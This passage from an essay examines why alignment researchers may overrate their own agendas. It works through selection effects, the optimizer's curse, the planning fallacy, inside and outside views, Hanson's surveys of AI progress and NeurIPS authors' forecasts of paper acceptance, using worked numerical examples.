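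The premise that researchers know other people's work only roughly is better supported, though the evidence is indirect. Andre and Falk surveyed more than 10,000 economists for *What's Worth Knowing?* (2025) and found that most wanted their field to be more relevant to policy, more multidisciplinary and more disruptive. The economists strongly underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed. If economists misjudge each other's opinions this badly, alignment researchers probably don't have an accurate picture of every other agenda's progress.

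### What more reading would change

Hidden failures make reading a riskier remedy than the war game suggests. Return to the good year, in which every agenda makes 14 units of progress, and suppose that unpublished failures make every other agenda look 4 units better than it is. A specialist who doesn't allow for this will see her own agenda's lead as follows:

| How closely she follows the others | Others publish everything | Others publish mostly successes |
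|---|---|---|
| Reads a little (weight 1/4) | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Reads as closely as her own field (weight 4/5) | 0 | −3.2 |

Reading other groups' work closely would remove the researcher's error if those groups published everything. But if they publish mostly successes, close reading leads her to put more trust in a record that flatters their work, and her small overestimate of her own agenda's standing becomes a larger underestimate. The size of the distortion is invented for this example, and she could correct for it if she knew roughly how much the other groups had left unpublished.

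A specialist can learn what other groups have achieved by reading their papers, which should help most in years when progress has surprised everyone. She can't learn from them which projects those groups dropped, or whether she has misjudged her own. She could find out about the dropped projects by asking people on other agendas what they had tried and given up on. Research groups could also publish a yearly count of abandoned projects. Eskreis-Winkler found that people changed their views on policy when they learned the true number of failures, so the count alone might help outsiders read the successes more sceptically.

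## Choosing an agenda because one already rates it highly

Differential weighting and differential information both describe people who already work on an agenda. But most researchers choose their agenda, and they tend to choose one they think well of. If the people who join an agenda are mostly those who overestimate it, specialists will overrate their own work before they have any gains to look at or any career to protect. Choice-driven overoptimism is the name for inflated expectations that arise because people choose the options they happen to overestimate.

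### Five equally good agendas

Suppose that five agendas are all worth 50 points. Each new researcher estimates the value of each agenda. Her errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of her estimates land between 40 and 60. She then joins the agenda she rated highest.

The highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. The average researcher therefore rates the agenda she joins at 50 + 10 × 1.163, or about 61.6. Since her errors average out to zero over the five agendas, her ratings of the other four must fall below 50 by a total of 11.6 points, which puts each at 50 − 11.6/4, or about 47.1. She therefore rates her own agenda 14.5 points above the others before anyone has done any research.

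A survey would record this gap as an own-agenda premium of 14.5 points. All five groups would show it, even though no member was biased in judging any single agenda.

The gap grows with the number of agendas that people consider:

| Agendas considered | Average rating of the one joined | Average rating of each one rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 47.1 | 14.5 |
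| 10 | 65.4 | 48.3 | 17.1 |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a term that James Smith and Robert Winkler seem to have coined in 2006. Their example, which the Effective Altruism Forum reproduces on its page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero, and estimates of their value with errors that have a standard deviation of one. People who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect a disappointment of 0.85, which matches the table's first row. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulations but still found that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. If one agenda is much better than the rest, most people will choose it for its merits, and their errors will matter less.

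A careful researcher would avoid this error by discounting her highest estimate. If she knew that agendas hardly differ in value, she would attribute her estimate of 61.6 to luck and lower it to about 50. Discounting also works if the agendas do differ. Suppose their true values average 50 and have a standard deviation of 10, the same as her errors. Her highest estimate will then average 66.4. She should keep only half of the excess over 50, which lowers the estimate to 58.2, the average true value of the agendas that such researchers join. Discounting doesn't change which agenda she joins, but it keeps her from expecting too much of it.

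It is hard to know how much to discount the estimates. Smith and Winkler recommend a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as does *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post. This analysis uses the spread of all the estimates to work out how far to pull each one back. Probably few graduate students do this before they pick a supervisor.

Even after discounting removes the overoptimism, people who join debate will rate it somewhat higher than outsiders do, because they will still tend to be those whose errors about it were on the high side. A higher rating among new recruits is therefore weak evidence that they are wrong. They are overoptimistic on average only if they fail to discount or start from mistaken beliefs about what agendas are usually worth.

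### People who start from different beliefs

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed how people could end up overoptimistic without making any mistake in their reasoning. His model has four steps:

1. Several people face the same possible actions, and each wants to succeed.
2. They disagree about how likely each action is to succeed, because they have different priors (the beliefs people hold before they look at the evidence).
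3. Each person takes the action that seems most likely to succeed.
4. Each is therefore more likely to have taken an action whose chances they overestimated than one whose chances they underestimated.

The second step requires that researchers have different priors. Economists usually assume that people disagree only because they have seen different evidence. On that assumption, a researcher who learns that most of her colleagues turned her agenda down should suspect that they know something she doesn't, and lower her estimate. If priors can differ, she can conclude instead that her colleagues' priors were wrong, and see no reason to lower it.

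The same assumption leads people to expect that they will outperform others. Suppose a debate researcher gives debate a 60% chance of working and control 40%, while a control researcher reverses the figures. Each thinks they are more likely to succeed than the other, and that the other is too optimistic about the agenda they chose.

Van den Steen also derives the tendency to credit success to one's own choice and blame failure on circumstances. In an invented example, a sound approach to debate produces a successful project 75% of the time, and an unsound one succeeds by luck 25% of the time. The debate researcher starts 80% sure that her approach is sound, and an outsider starts 40% sure. Both then update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

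| Belief that the approach is sound | Debate researcher | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 80% | 40% |
| After a success | 92% | 67% |
| After a failure | 57% | 18% |

After a failure, the researcher thinks her approach is probably sound and she was unlucky, while the outsider thinks the approach was probably at fault. After a success, she gives the approach more of the credit than the outsider does. She looks defensive, even though both of them have treated the evidence in exactly the same way.

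In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), Van den Steen adds that two people's estimates of their own contributions to a joint result often add up to more than 100%. If interpretability and control researchers both worked on a model and it turned out safer, each group could sincerely claim most of the credit. He also shows that these biases hinder learning, as the table illustrates, because someone who attributes failures to bad luck has little reason to change course.

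The model's weakness is that it doesn't explain where the priors come from. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, points out that this approach typically puts no structure on them, so it doesn't necessarily predict when overoptimism will be large or small.

### Choosing a house

The five-agenda calculation predicts that people will overestimate the option they are going to choose before they choose it, when they have no decision to justify. Wishful thinking doesn't obviously predict this. Daniel Feiler, Jordan Tong and Anastasia Ivantsova tested the prediction in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, which reports four studies with students and managers.

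*Curb Your Enthusiasm*, an article from Feiler's business school, Tuck, describes two of the experiments. In one, people looked at the listings for six recently sold houses, picked the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. Their estimates were significantly too high compared with those of people whom the researchers had randomly assigned a single house. In a later experiment, people overestimated the price of the house they would choose even before they chose it.

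If people were just bad at pricing houses, or liked every house they saw, they would have overestimated the randomly assigned houses by as much as the ones they chose. They had nothing invested in these houses and no reason to hope that a stranger had got a good price.

Across the four studies, the overoptimism was worse when the options' true values were closer together, when those values were more uncertain, and when there were more options to choose from. The value of alignment agendas is quite uncertain, and one public list has roughly 70 of them, though a newcomer may seriously consider only three or four. Nobody knows whether the agendas' true values are close together.

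Feiler advises people to "pick the one that looks best, then curb your expectations for it". This suits a researcher choosing an agenda, because overoptimism of this kind doesn't make her choice a bad one. In the five-agenda example, she loses nothing by joining the agenda she overrates. Her inflated estimate does harm later if she uses it to advise a funder or a student.

### Projects that nobody tried

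People can also fail to discount their estimates because of where they get their evidence. Jehiel considers investors who judge a new project by looking at past projects that gave them the same impression. They see only the projects that were carried out and don't allow for the ones that were rejected.

In his example, half of all possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. A lucrative business is equally likely to give an investor a good or a medium first impression, and a poor one is equally likely to give a bad or a medium one. A business that gives a medium impression therefore has a 50% chance of being lucrative, and Jehiel sets the costs high enough that investors should turn it down. Two investors can get different impressions of the same business because they notice different things.

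Suppose that all the existing businesses belong to rational investors, who opened only when their impression was good. All of these businesses are lucrative. A newcomer who looks at them will get a medium impression of half, see that those succeeded, and conclude that a medium impression guarantees success. If the owners had opened on both good and medium impressions, some of the businesses would be poor, and the newcomer would estimate the chance of success at two thirds, which is still too high but closer to the truth. Rational investors therefore make naive ones more overoptimistic, because the businesses they open have a better record.

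This problem would remain even if every alignment group published every failed experiment, because a project that a supervisor talks a student out of produces no results. A newcomer with a middling idea might find that most published ideas that look as middling as hers had worked, and not realise that the researchers who pursued them had seen something in them that she couldn't. The published record would mislead her more as the field got better at rejecting weak projects.

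In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) tested the model in an experiment. Each project had three scores from 1 to 10 and succeeded if they added up to at least 22, which happens about one time in six. Players saw one of the three scores before deciding whether to invest. They also saw the outcomes of earlier projects, but only those that somebody had invested in. The researchers had explained exactly how the data arose, so players could in principle have corrected for the missing projects, but they didn't, and they invested too readily. The error got worse for naive players when an unbiased computer replaced one in three of the humans, as Jehiel had predicted. It disappeared when players judged past projects almost the same way as the people who had invested in them.

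In a second experiment, Barron and colleagues compared each person's investments with their choices in two lotteries. One lottery used the odds a fully rational person would work out, and the other used the odds implied by taking the record at face value. An overwhelming majority of people behaved at least partly as if they had taken the record at face value. Simplifying the process that generated the data reduced the error, but much of it remained.

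These results explain why people might expect too much of projects in general, but not why they would rate their own agenda above others. Explaining that requires the further assumption that newcomers mostly study the record of the agenda they are about to join, which seems likely but isn't tested by the experiments. Jehiel does note that his investors would each expect to outperform the others, because each would think they were better at picking projects.

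### Becoming surer while deciding

New recruits could also overrate an agenda because they talked themselves into it while deciding whether to join. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) gave entrepreneurs an introduction to a possible business, either a laundry additive or a surface for wooden furniture. The entrepreneurs then read four more pieces of information, on distribution, market size, production and promotion. The researchers had written and pretested these to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the business, so reading them should not have changed anyone's confidence.

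The entrepreneurs read neutral information as support for whichever decision they were leaning towards. This made them more confident, which led them to distort the next piece of information further. It happened whether they were leaning towards the business or against it, so general enthusiasm for new ventures can't explain it. Boyle and colleagues review earlier studies that found the same distortion among doctors and auditors, at about 15% of the possible maximum. Those studies also found that people don't notice themselves doing it.

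Someone torn between control and interpretability might therefore read ten more papers and become surer of the one she already slightly preferred. If random error were the only cause of overrating, the extra reading would make her estimates more accurate and she would overrate her chosen agenda less, but if she distorts what she reads, she could end up overrating it more. One could check this by asking applicants to rate several agendas early in their search and again just before they choose.

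### Telling the explanations apart

A premium alone doesn't show why people rate their own project above similar ones. In a 1988 survey that Boyle and colleagues cite, a third of entrepreneurs were certain that their own business would succeed, and 85% gave it better than even odds. Only 11% were certain that another business like theirs would succeed, and 48% gave it better than even odds. The entrepreneurs had chosen their business, knew it in detail and had a large stake in it, so selection, information and commitment could each explain the gap.

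The explanations differ in when the premium should appear and what should change it:

| Source of the premium | On joining | With more time in the agenda | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (people join what they overestimate) | Already there | Need not grow, and shrinks if people learn | Falls, though perhaps slowly |
| Information (people see their own gains best) | Small | Changes as they see more of their own results | Falls |
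| Commitment and career interest | Small, unless deciding has already created it | Grows as people have more to lose | Holds up |

In the five-agenda example, the premium caused by selection shrinks as researchers get more evidence. If each researcher gets a second, equally reliable estimate of every agenda after a year and averages it with the first, the premium falls from 14.5 points to 7.3. If she gets a second estimate only of her own agenda, it falls to 8.7. Something other than selection would have to explain a premium that kept growing.

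Unfortunately, the predictions overlap once people have different priors. The calculation that left the debate researcher 57% sure of her approach after a failure gave her no career stake in it, yet a survey might count her as resisting bad news out of commitment. *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011) adds that people with different priors overestimate the precision of their estimates, and tend to do so more as they collect more data. So growing certainty among experienced researchers isn't proof of commitment either. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* proposes that excessive optimism lasts partly because people also mark down the options they passed over.

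A better test would compare people who started with the same opinion of an agenda but differ in whether they went on to work on it. Suppose a training programme has too many applicants for its debate projects and fills the places by lottery, so that winners and losers should start with the same high opinion of debate. If selection and differing priors are the whole explanation, both groups should react alike when a prominent debate result fails to replicate. If the winners make more excuses for the failure, they have probably acquired a stake in debate or know something about the result that the losers don't.

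A programme could also assign some willing newcomers to agendas at random, as Feiler and his colleagues did with houses. These newcomers shouldn't rate their agenda unusually highly on the first day, because they didn't choose it. If they did after six months, selection couldn't be the cause. Few researchers would accept random assignment for their whole career, but some might for a short first project.

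Comparing junior and senior researchers in a single survey is much easier, but it can badly mislead because people leave. Suppose that half of an agenda's recruits rate it 18 points higher than outsiders do, and the other half rate it 11 points higher. Nobody changes their mind, but the less enthusiastic half leaves within five years. Newcomers will then rate the agenda an average of 14.5 points higher than outsiders do, and veterans 18 points higher, so experience will seem to have made people more partial. If the keenest people left instead, perhaps to start their own organisations, experience could seem to have made people less partial.

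People who leave an agenda also distort the outsiders' ratings. Someone who gives up on agent foundations and moves to control now counts as an outsider to agent foundations, and perhaps an unusually harsh one. The remedy is to survey the same people every year, starting before they choose an agenda and continuing after they leave it.

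## Inside views, outside views and forecasts of progress

A researcher assigned to an agenda at random would still have to forecast how it will turn out, and most people forecast a project by thinking through its steps. Psychologists have found that this makes people too optimistic about their own projects. But someone can be too optimistic about a project without overrating it relative to its rivals, and correcting the optimism in the usual way can leave the comparison as wrong as before.

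*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. Singular information concerns the case itself, such as the author and plot of a new novel. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. Forecasting from the details of the specific problem is now called taking the inside view, and forecasting from how similar projects usually go is called taking the outside view.

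The inside view produces optimism partly because it makes it easy to overlook how small risks combine. A building goes up on schedule only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no freak weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. Suppose an alignment agenda depends on five experiments all succeeding, and each has an independent 80% chance. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A researcher who considers the experiments one at a time can easily miss that the plan as a whole will probably fail.

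Specialists know their cases in detail and are intensely involved in them. Kahneman and Tversky add that either can keep people from seeing that other cases are relevant.

### Eight years for a textbook

The best-known example comes from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). In 1976 Kahneman was on a team designing a course on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. According to Kahneman's later account for McKinsey Quarterly, the team already planned to teach this method of collecting estimates privately.

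Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had given up and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team ignored this and finished about eight years later. The expert had presumably estimated 18 to 30 months like everyone else, even though he was the only one who knew how long similar teams had taken.

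The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect your own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 more days, and those who finished during the study took 55.5. Fewer than a third met the date they had called most likely. When asked to assume everything would go as badly as it possibly could, the students predicted 48.6 days on average, and more than half missed their own worst-case date.

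The forecasts were still informative. Their correlation with the actual times was 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. If alignment researchers are similar, a funder who asks for a timetable for every agenda might get dates that are all too early but in roughly the right order. This would work only if the researchers on different agendas were about equally optimistic.

Remembering the past did little to help. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students who received no special instructions expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Students who first described how close to the deadline they usually finished were just as optimistic, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. The optimism disappeared only among students who also wrote a story, based on their past experience,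 in which they finished this assignment at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, but their individual forecasts were no more accurate because some were now too pessimistic. The warning about neglecting competitors had much the same effect on the trivia players.

### Leaving out the rivals

A plan for debate research lists the experiments that debate researchers intend to run, but not how often such plans have worked or what control researchers will achieve in the meantime. Taking the outside view adds the track record of similar plans, but not the expected progress of rival agendas. In the curriculum story, Kahneman had to ask separately how long such projects take and how his team compared with the others.

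Buehler and colleagues' last experiment shows that the two errors can occur separately. They asked another group of students to predict when individual students from the computer-assignment study would finish. These observers saw the student's own forecast, along with the student's thoughts about the task, the student's past record, or both. On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days, while the students had predicted 5.5 and taken 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record when explaining their forecasts, compared with 2% of the students. Observers were also about four times as likely to mention possible problems.

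Suppose one person makes both kinds of forecast, expecting to finish in 5.5 days and everyone else to take 8.5. She thinks she is three days ahead, but they will all finish at the same time. Optimism about herself accounts for 1.3 of those days, and pessimism about the others accounts for 1.7. If she completely corrected her planning fallacy, she would still think she was 1.7 days ahead.

People compare projects unfairly when they judge their own by its plan and others by their track record. Suppose every alignment agenda has a plan that, taken at face value, gives it a 60% chance of producing a method that developers will rely on, but only 20% of similar research programmes have ever produced one. A researcher who made this mistake would give their own agenda a 60% chance of success and every other agenda 20%.

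| How she forecasts her own agenda | How she forecasts a rival agenda | Her agenda's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| From its plan (60%) | From its plan (60%) | 0 |
| From its plan (60%) | From the record (20%) | +40 points |
| From the record (20%) | From the record (20%) | 0 |
| From the record (20%) | From its plan (60%) | −40 points |

In the first row, the forecasts for both agendas are far too optimistic, but the comparison between them is right. A specialist would naturally make the forecasts in the second row, because she knows her own plan in detail and may never have seen the rival's. A conscientious researcher could make those in the last row if she has read about the planning fallacy and lowers the forecast for her own agenda, but then believes what a rival tells her about theirs.

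Experts on forecasting also treat the two errors separately. *Delusions of Success* (Flyvbjerg, 2013), a comment on a later article by Lovallo and Kahneman, lists their work on competitor neglect beside their work on overoptimism and the outside view. Flyvbjerg thinks they underrate a further problem, which is that people deliberately "cook" forecasts to get their projects started. A record of past outcomes offers some protection against that too, because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty about the current plan.

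### The terms change meaning

People in AI safety often use "inside view" in a different sense. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher who works on interpretability, defines it roughly as a clear argument in one's own head that runs from reasonable starting beliefs to a conclusion, without deferring to other people. The outside view is then what one believes because smart people believe it. Nanda notes that forecasters draw the distinction differently. Others use "outside view" even more broadly, for anything from extrapolating a trend to a feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true.

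The same belief can be an inside view in one sense and an outside view in the other. A researcher who studies the history of science and concludes for herself that most research programmes fail has an inside view in Nanda's sense, but she reached it by taking the outside view in Kahneman's. If a student believes in debate because his supervisor has a detailed plan for it, he has an outside view in Nanda's sense because he is deferring, but the forecast he has borrowed is an inside view in Kahneman's. A researcher can therefore follow the advice to "form an inside view" and still consider the record of similar projects.

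Nanda gives four reasons for forming one's own views: to get closer to the truth, to keep the community's thinking healthy, to stay motivated, and to do better research. He is unconvinced by the first, since it isn't hard to find people who are smarter and have thought about a question for longer. He takes the second more seriously because of cascades. For example, Nanda believes something only because Alice does, and Bob then believes it partly because both of them do. He cares most about staying motivated and doing better research.

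Nanda's practical advice is mostly about other people. He suggests asking researchers how, concretely, their work reduces the risk from AI and why they aren't working on something else, then repeating their answers back until they agree with the summary. Before deferring to anyone, he would ask whether that person would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians learn whether their proofs work, while moral philosophers get much less feedback. Alignment researchers probably fall in between, depending on the agenda. Nanda himself defers a lot on big decisions.

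Nanda later wrote that people in the field often wildly overrate inside views. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this missed their main purpose, which is to enable better research rather than truer beliefs. Nanda broadly agreed. Shah's case rests on an example with two people:

1. Alice is an expert with a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and what might prevent it. Bob is new to the field and trusts her.
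2. Bob asks what he should work on. Alice compresses her whole picture into one phrase and says "robustness of neural networks", which means keeping them reliable under unfamiliar or hostile conditions.
3. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve some kind of robustness that Alice didn't mean, because he doesn't know the considerations behind her answer. Shah gives him perhaps a 1% chance of making valuable progress.
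4. Suppose Bob thinks the matter through and comes to prefer impact regularisation, which means penalising AI systems for having large effects on the world. He understands why it might help, so his chance of making valuable progress there is perhaps 50%.
5. Alice is still more likely than Bob to be right about which topic is better. But Bob should choose robustness only if progress on it is worth more than 50 times as much, and it probably isn't.

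The odds would change if Alice could supervise Bob, because she could supply the considerations he lacks. Shah also thinks choosing a topic benefits from a broader view than an interpretability researcher needs for everyday work.

Nanda gives a similar example. If ten good researchers all believe different things, he should give each a 10% chance of being right, but he would get more done by picking one at random, completely adopting that person's views and working from them. This assumes that a researcher who dabbles in ten agendas never learns enough to be much use to any of them. If a tenth of his time on an agenda produced a tenth of the results, working on all ten would have the same expected value as picking one.

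A researcher who takes this advice can honestly answer the question "how promising is your agenda?" either by saying that she works as if it were right or by saying that she thinks it has a 10% chance of being right. If all ten researchers gave the first answer, a survey would show them rating their own agendas far above the others, even though nobody had misjudged the odds. Surveyors could avoid this by asking for both answers, as Nanda does when he separates what he concludes from his own reasoning from what he believes all things considered. Researchers who act on a view for years may also forget that it began as a bet. Neither Nanda's advice nor Shah's example shows how often this happens.

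### A test on AI researchers

If specialists generally overrate progress in their own area, we would expect AI researchers to have overestimated how close their subfields were to human-level abilities. In 2012, Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, began asking AI researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level abilities their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years.

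Most respondents said 10% or less. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later updated) lists the answers, which include 5% from Melanie Mitchell for analogical reasoning, 20% from Claire Cardie for natural language processing, and less than 1% from Aaron Dollar for robotic grasping. But Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) had already passed human level twenty years earlier, and Henry Kautz said that they had been at human level then and had since moved beyond it. Francesca Rossi gave 10% for constraint reasoning, which sounds like much the same subject, so the respondents may have meant different things by "human level".

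In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson asked people to judge progress in each field as they had conceived of the field twenty years before. Otherwise they could define the field in hindsight by whatever had gone well, and report a lot of progress. The same precaution would help in judging alignment agendas, since researchers often revise an agenda's aims as they go.

Hanson then used what he called an outside view calculation to estimate that, at past rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. Mitchell's answer, for example, was 5% in 20 years, which implies 400 years for the whole distance. Twenty of those years had passed when she answered in 2012 and 28 had passed by 2020, leaving 372. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* also gives 372 years as the median for Hanson's whole survey. It applies the same method to a larger 2016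 survey of machine learning researchers, who judged progress over however long they had worked in their area.

| Whose answers | Median years from 2020 to human level | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey: everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016: at least 20 years in the subfield | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016: at least 10 years in the subfield | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016: under 10 years in the subfield | 24 | 2044 |
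| 2016: people who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| 2016: people who named a narrow subfield | 44 | 2064 |

The long forecasts look badly wrong in late 2026. AI models have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It would be very hard to argue that language processing still has most of the distance to go, as Cardie's 20% implied in 2013. Even the forecasts of 2052 and 2056 may turn out to be too late. Progress in robotics is harder to grade, because fluency in language doesn't help much with physical tasks such as picking up a cup.

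These specialists were not too optimistic about their own subfields. Those with the most experience gave estimates that implied the longest waits, and people judging a narrow subfield implied longer waits than people judging machine learning as a whole. AI Impacts found the second result odd, because AI should reach human level in some subfields before it does in all of them. The group offered two explanations for the effect of experience. Most of the progress may have been recent, so newcomers had seen only the fast years, or newcomers may have overestimated the significance of their progress. In hindsight, the first explanation seems more likely, although only eight respondents had been in their subfield for twenty years.

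The specialists may not have been too pessimistic either. Mitchell said only that her field had covered 5% of the distance, which may have been true. The forecast of 372 years comes from assuming a constant pace. If the pace had instead doubled every decade, her field would have covered four times as much in each twenty-year period as in the one before (5%, then 20%, then 80%) and reached human level about 39 years after she answered, not 380. Mitchell had noticed no acceleration, but 67% of the researchers in the 2016 survey said that progress in their subfield was speeding up.

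Hanson's sample was also informal: Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, pointed out in 2016 that the respondents were just people he happened to ask. Forecasts of narrower achievements were not pessimistic overall. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked AI experts' predicted dates for particular milestones and found that six were too early and six too late.

The survey is evidence against the idea that closeness to a field always makes people optimistic about it. It is a weaker test of the claim about comparison, because Hanson didn't ask Mitchell about robotics or Dollar about analogies. Every specialist could have thought that their own subfield was progressing slowly and the others even more slowly. It is just as possible that they thought the others were progressing faster, as the trivia players' reactions to hard categories would suggest.

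### What counts as a similar project?

Hanson used each subfield's own past to forecast its future. He could have got a different answer by using other technologies, or other fields whose budgets and computing power were growing quickly. Forecasters call the set of similar cases a reference class, and the accuracy of an outside view depends on how well that class is chosen.

Kahneman and Tversky describe choosing a reference class as a trade-off between having more data and having more similar cases. A publisher predicting a novel's sales can look at all hardback novels, which provide plenty of data but may have little in common with this one, or at the author's earlier books, which are more similar but may number only three. For an alignment agenda, the broad class might be all attempts to turn a scientific idea into a working technology, and the narrow one might be earlier alignment agendas.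 Most of those are only a few years old, and nobody yet knows which will work on much more capable systems. Kahneman and Tversky accept that some problems are close to unique, and give predicting when leukaemia will be cured as an example.

Researchers taking an outside view have a lot of room to choose a flattering reference class. An interpretability researcher could compare her work to early microscopy, while a sceptic could compare it to phrenology. Both would be taking an outside view, but their conclusions would mostly reflect what they already thought. They could reduce the problem by agreeing on a class before looking up its record, and by using the same class for every agenda they compare.

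Dissimilar projects can be easier to compare by how far they miss their plans than by their results. Kahneman and Tversky suggest predicting how far a project will exceed its budget instead of what it will cost, because overruns depend on how realistic the planners are, and planning realistically is much the same problem in every project. Alignment groups could likewise record what they expect to achieve each year and later count how much of it they achieved. This would allow comparisons between agendas with few results in common, such as debate and agent foundations, because researchers on both make plans and fall short of them.

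With such a record, a specialist could use Kahneman and Tversky's correction:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (first guess − class average), where r ≈ 2p − 1

Here p is how often she could pick the more successful of two projects, and r is an estimate of how closely her guesses follow the results. The formula is a version of the shrinkage described earlier. Suppose that alignment groups usually achieve 40% of what they plan, and she expects her own to achieve 80%. If p is 65%, r is 0.3 and her corrected forecast is 40 + 0.3 × 40, or 52%. She should still be quite uncertain about that figure, because under standard assumptions her range of likely outcomes should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for all groups, or only about 5% narrower.

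Her forecast is still above average, as it should be if her impressions carry any information. But the correction also shrinks the differences between agendas. If she would initially have given a rival agenda 50%, her own agenda's lead falls from 30 points to 9. The class average cancels out when the two are compared, so any remaining lead depends on what she knows about each agenda, and she probably knows far more about her own.

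## How scientists rate their own papers, trials and conduct

Kahneman and Tversky's correction requires knowing how often a forecaster can pick the more successful of two projects. Nobody has measured this for alignment agendas, partly because few have clearly succeeded or failed. But researchers can compare other scientists' expectations with the results, because conferences accept or reject papers within months and it is clear whether a clinical trial finished on time. Most of these scientists were far too optimistic about their work, although they had some ability to tell which of their own papers were better.

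### Forecasts for a conference

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences, and in computer science a conference paper is often the final publication. In 2021, 23,882 authors submitted 9,034 papers to it. Four days after the deadline, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues began asking these authors to estimate the chance that each of their papers would be accepted (*How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions*, 2024). In the question, the researchers reminded them that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years.

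Authors gave 9,907 forecasts of their own papers' chances of acceptance at NeurIPS, with a median of 70%. NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of all papers, and only 27% of the forecasts were for accepted papers, so the authors who answered hadn't written much better papers than everyone else. About half of the forecasts were 75% or higher, and more than 5% were 100%. Forecasts of up to 35% were about right, but above that level they had no correlation with acceptance, so a paper given a 90% chance by its author was no more likely to get in than one given 50%.

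These authors judged each paper on its own, but acceptance depended on the competition, because NeurIPS accepts a fairly steady share of papers. For the forecasts to come true on average, it would have had to accept about two and a half times as many of their papers. Neglecting the competition could explain some of the error, and so could selection, since people submit the papers they think well of, including many they overrate. Students facing hard trivia categories were too pessimistic about beating an opponent, whereas these authors were too optimistic about a contest that most entrants lose, perhaps because finishing a decent paper feels more like an easy category.

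The authors may also have exaggerated their chances. Rastogi and colleagues promised them confidentiality, but anyone who feared that reviewers might see the forecasts had a reason to sound confident. Predicting acceptance also isn't quite the same as judging quality. An earlier survey at an engineering education conference, which Rastogi and colleagues cite, asked about quality directly, and 75% of authors rated their paper higher than its reviewers did on average.

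Rastogi and colleagues compared groups of authors using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection). Lower scores are better. Men scored 0.40 and women 0.44, a small but statistically significant difference. Authors invited to review papers for the conference scored 0.36 and those invited to oversee the reviewers scored 0.33, but this difference was not statistically significant. All four groups did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

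Authors invited to review predicted the acceptance of their own papers more accurately than those who were not invited. Reviewing may teach people how often papers are rejected, but experienced researchers may also write papers that are accepted more often, which would make equally optimistic predictions more accurate.

After the first reviews came back, Rastogi and colleagues asked authors whether their view of their paper's scientific contribution had changed. About half of the 4,435 answers were yes. Even for papers that NeurIPS later rejected, the author's view had become more positive in more than 30% of the answers. A reviewer can point out a strength and still recommend rejection, so these authors weren't necessarily being stubborn. But only 12% of those eligible replied, and some authors with bad reviews had already withdrawn their papers.

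### Ranking one's own papers

Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors with several submissions to rank their papers by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Ranking an author's papers by the author's forecast of each one's chance of acceptance gave very similar results, even though most of the forecasts were useless for comparing papers by different authors.

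This could be because some authors are more optimistic than others. Suppose an optimistic author gives her two papers 90% and 80% chances of acceptance, a pessimistic author gives his 50% and 40%, and the first paper of each gets in. Both authors ranked their own papers correctly, but the optimistic author's rejected paper had a higher forecast than the pessimistic author's accepted one.

It isn't clear how much better than 66% anyone could do. When co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed 32% of the time. Two independent NeurIPS committees judged a tenth of the submissions that year and reached different decisions on 23% of them. So some of the mismatches between authors and the conference were probably the conference's mistakes.

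ICML, another large machine learning conference, has tested whether authors' rankings of their own papers could improve its reviews. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 papers. The conference accepted about 38% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest. The authors were only slightly overconfident about their rankings. On average, they estimated a 36.6% chance that reviewers would score their lowest-ranked paper at least as high as their highest-ranked one, and this happened to 42.2% of them.

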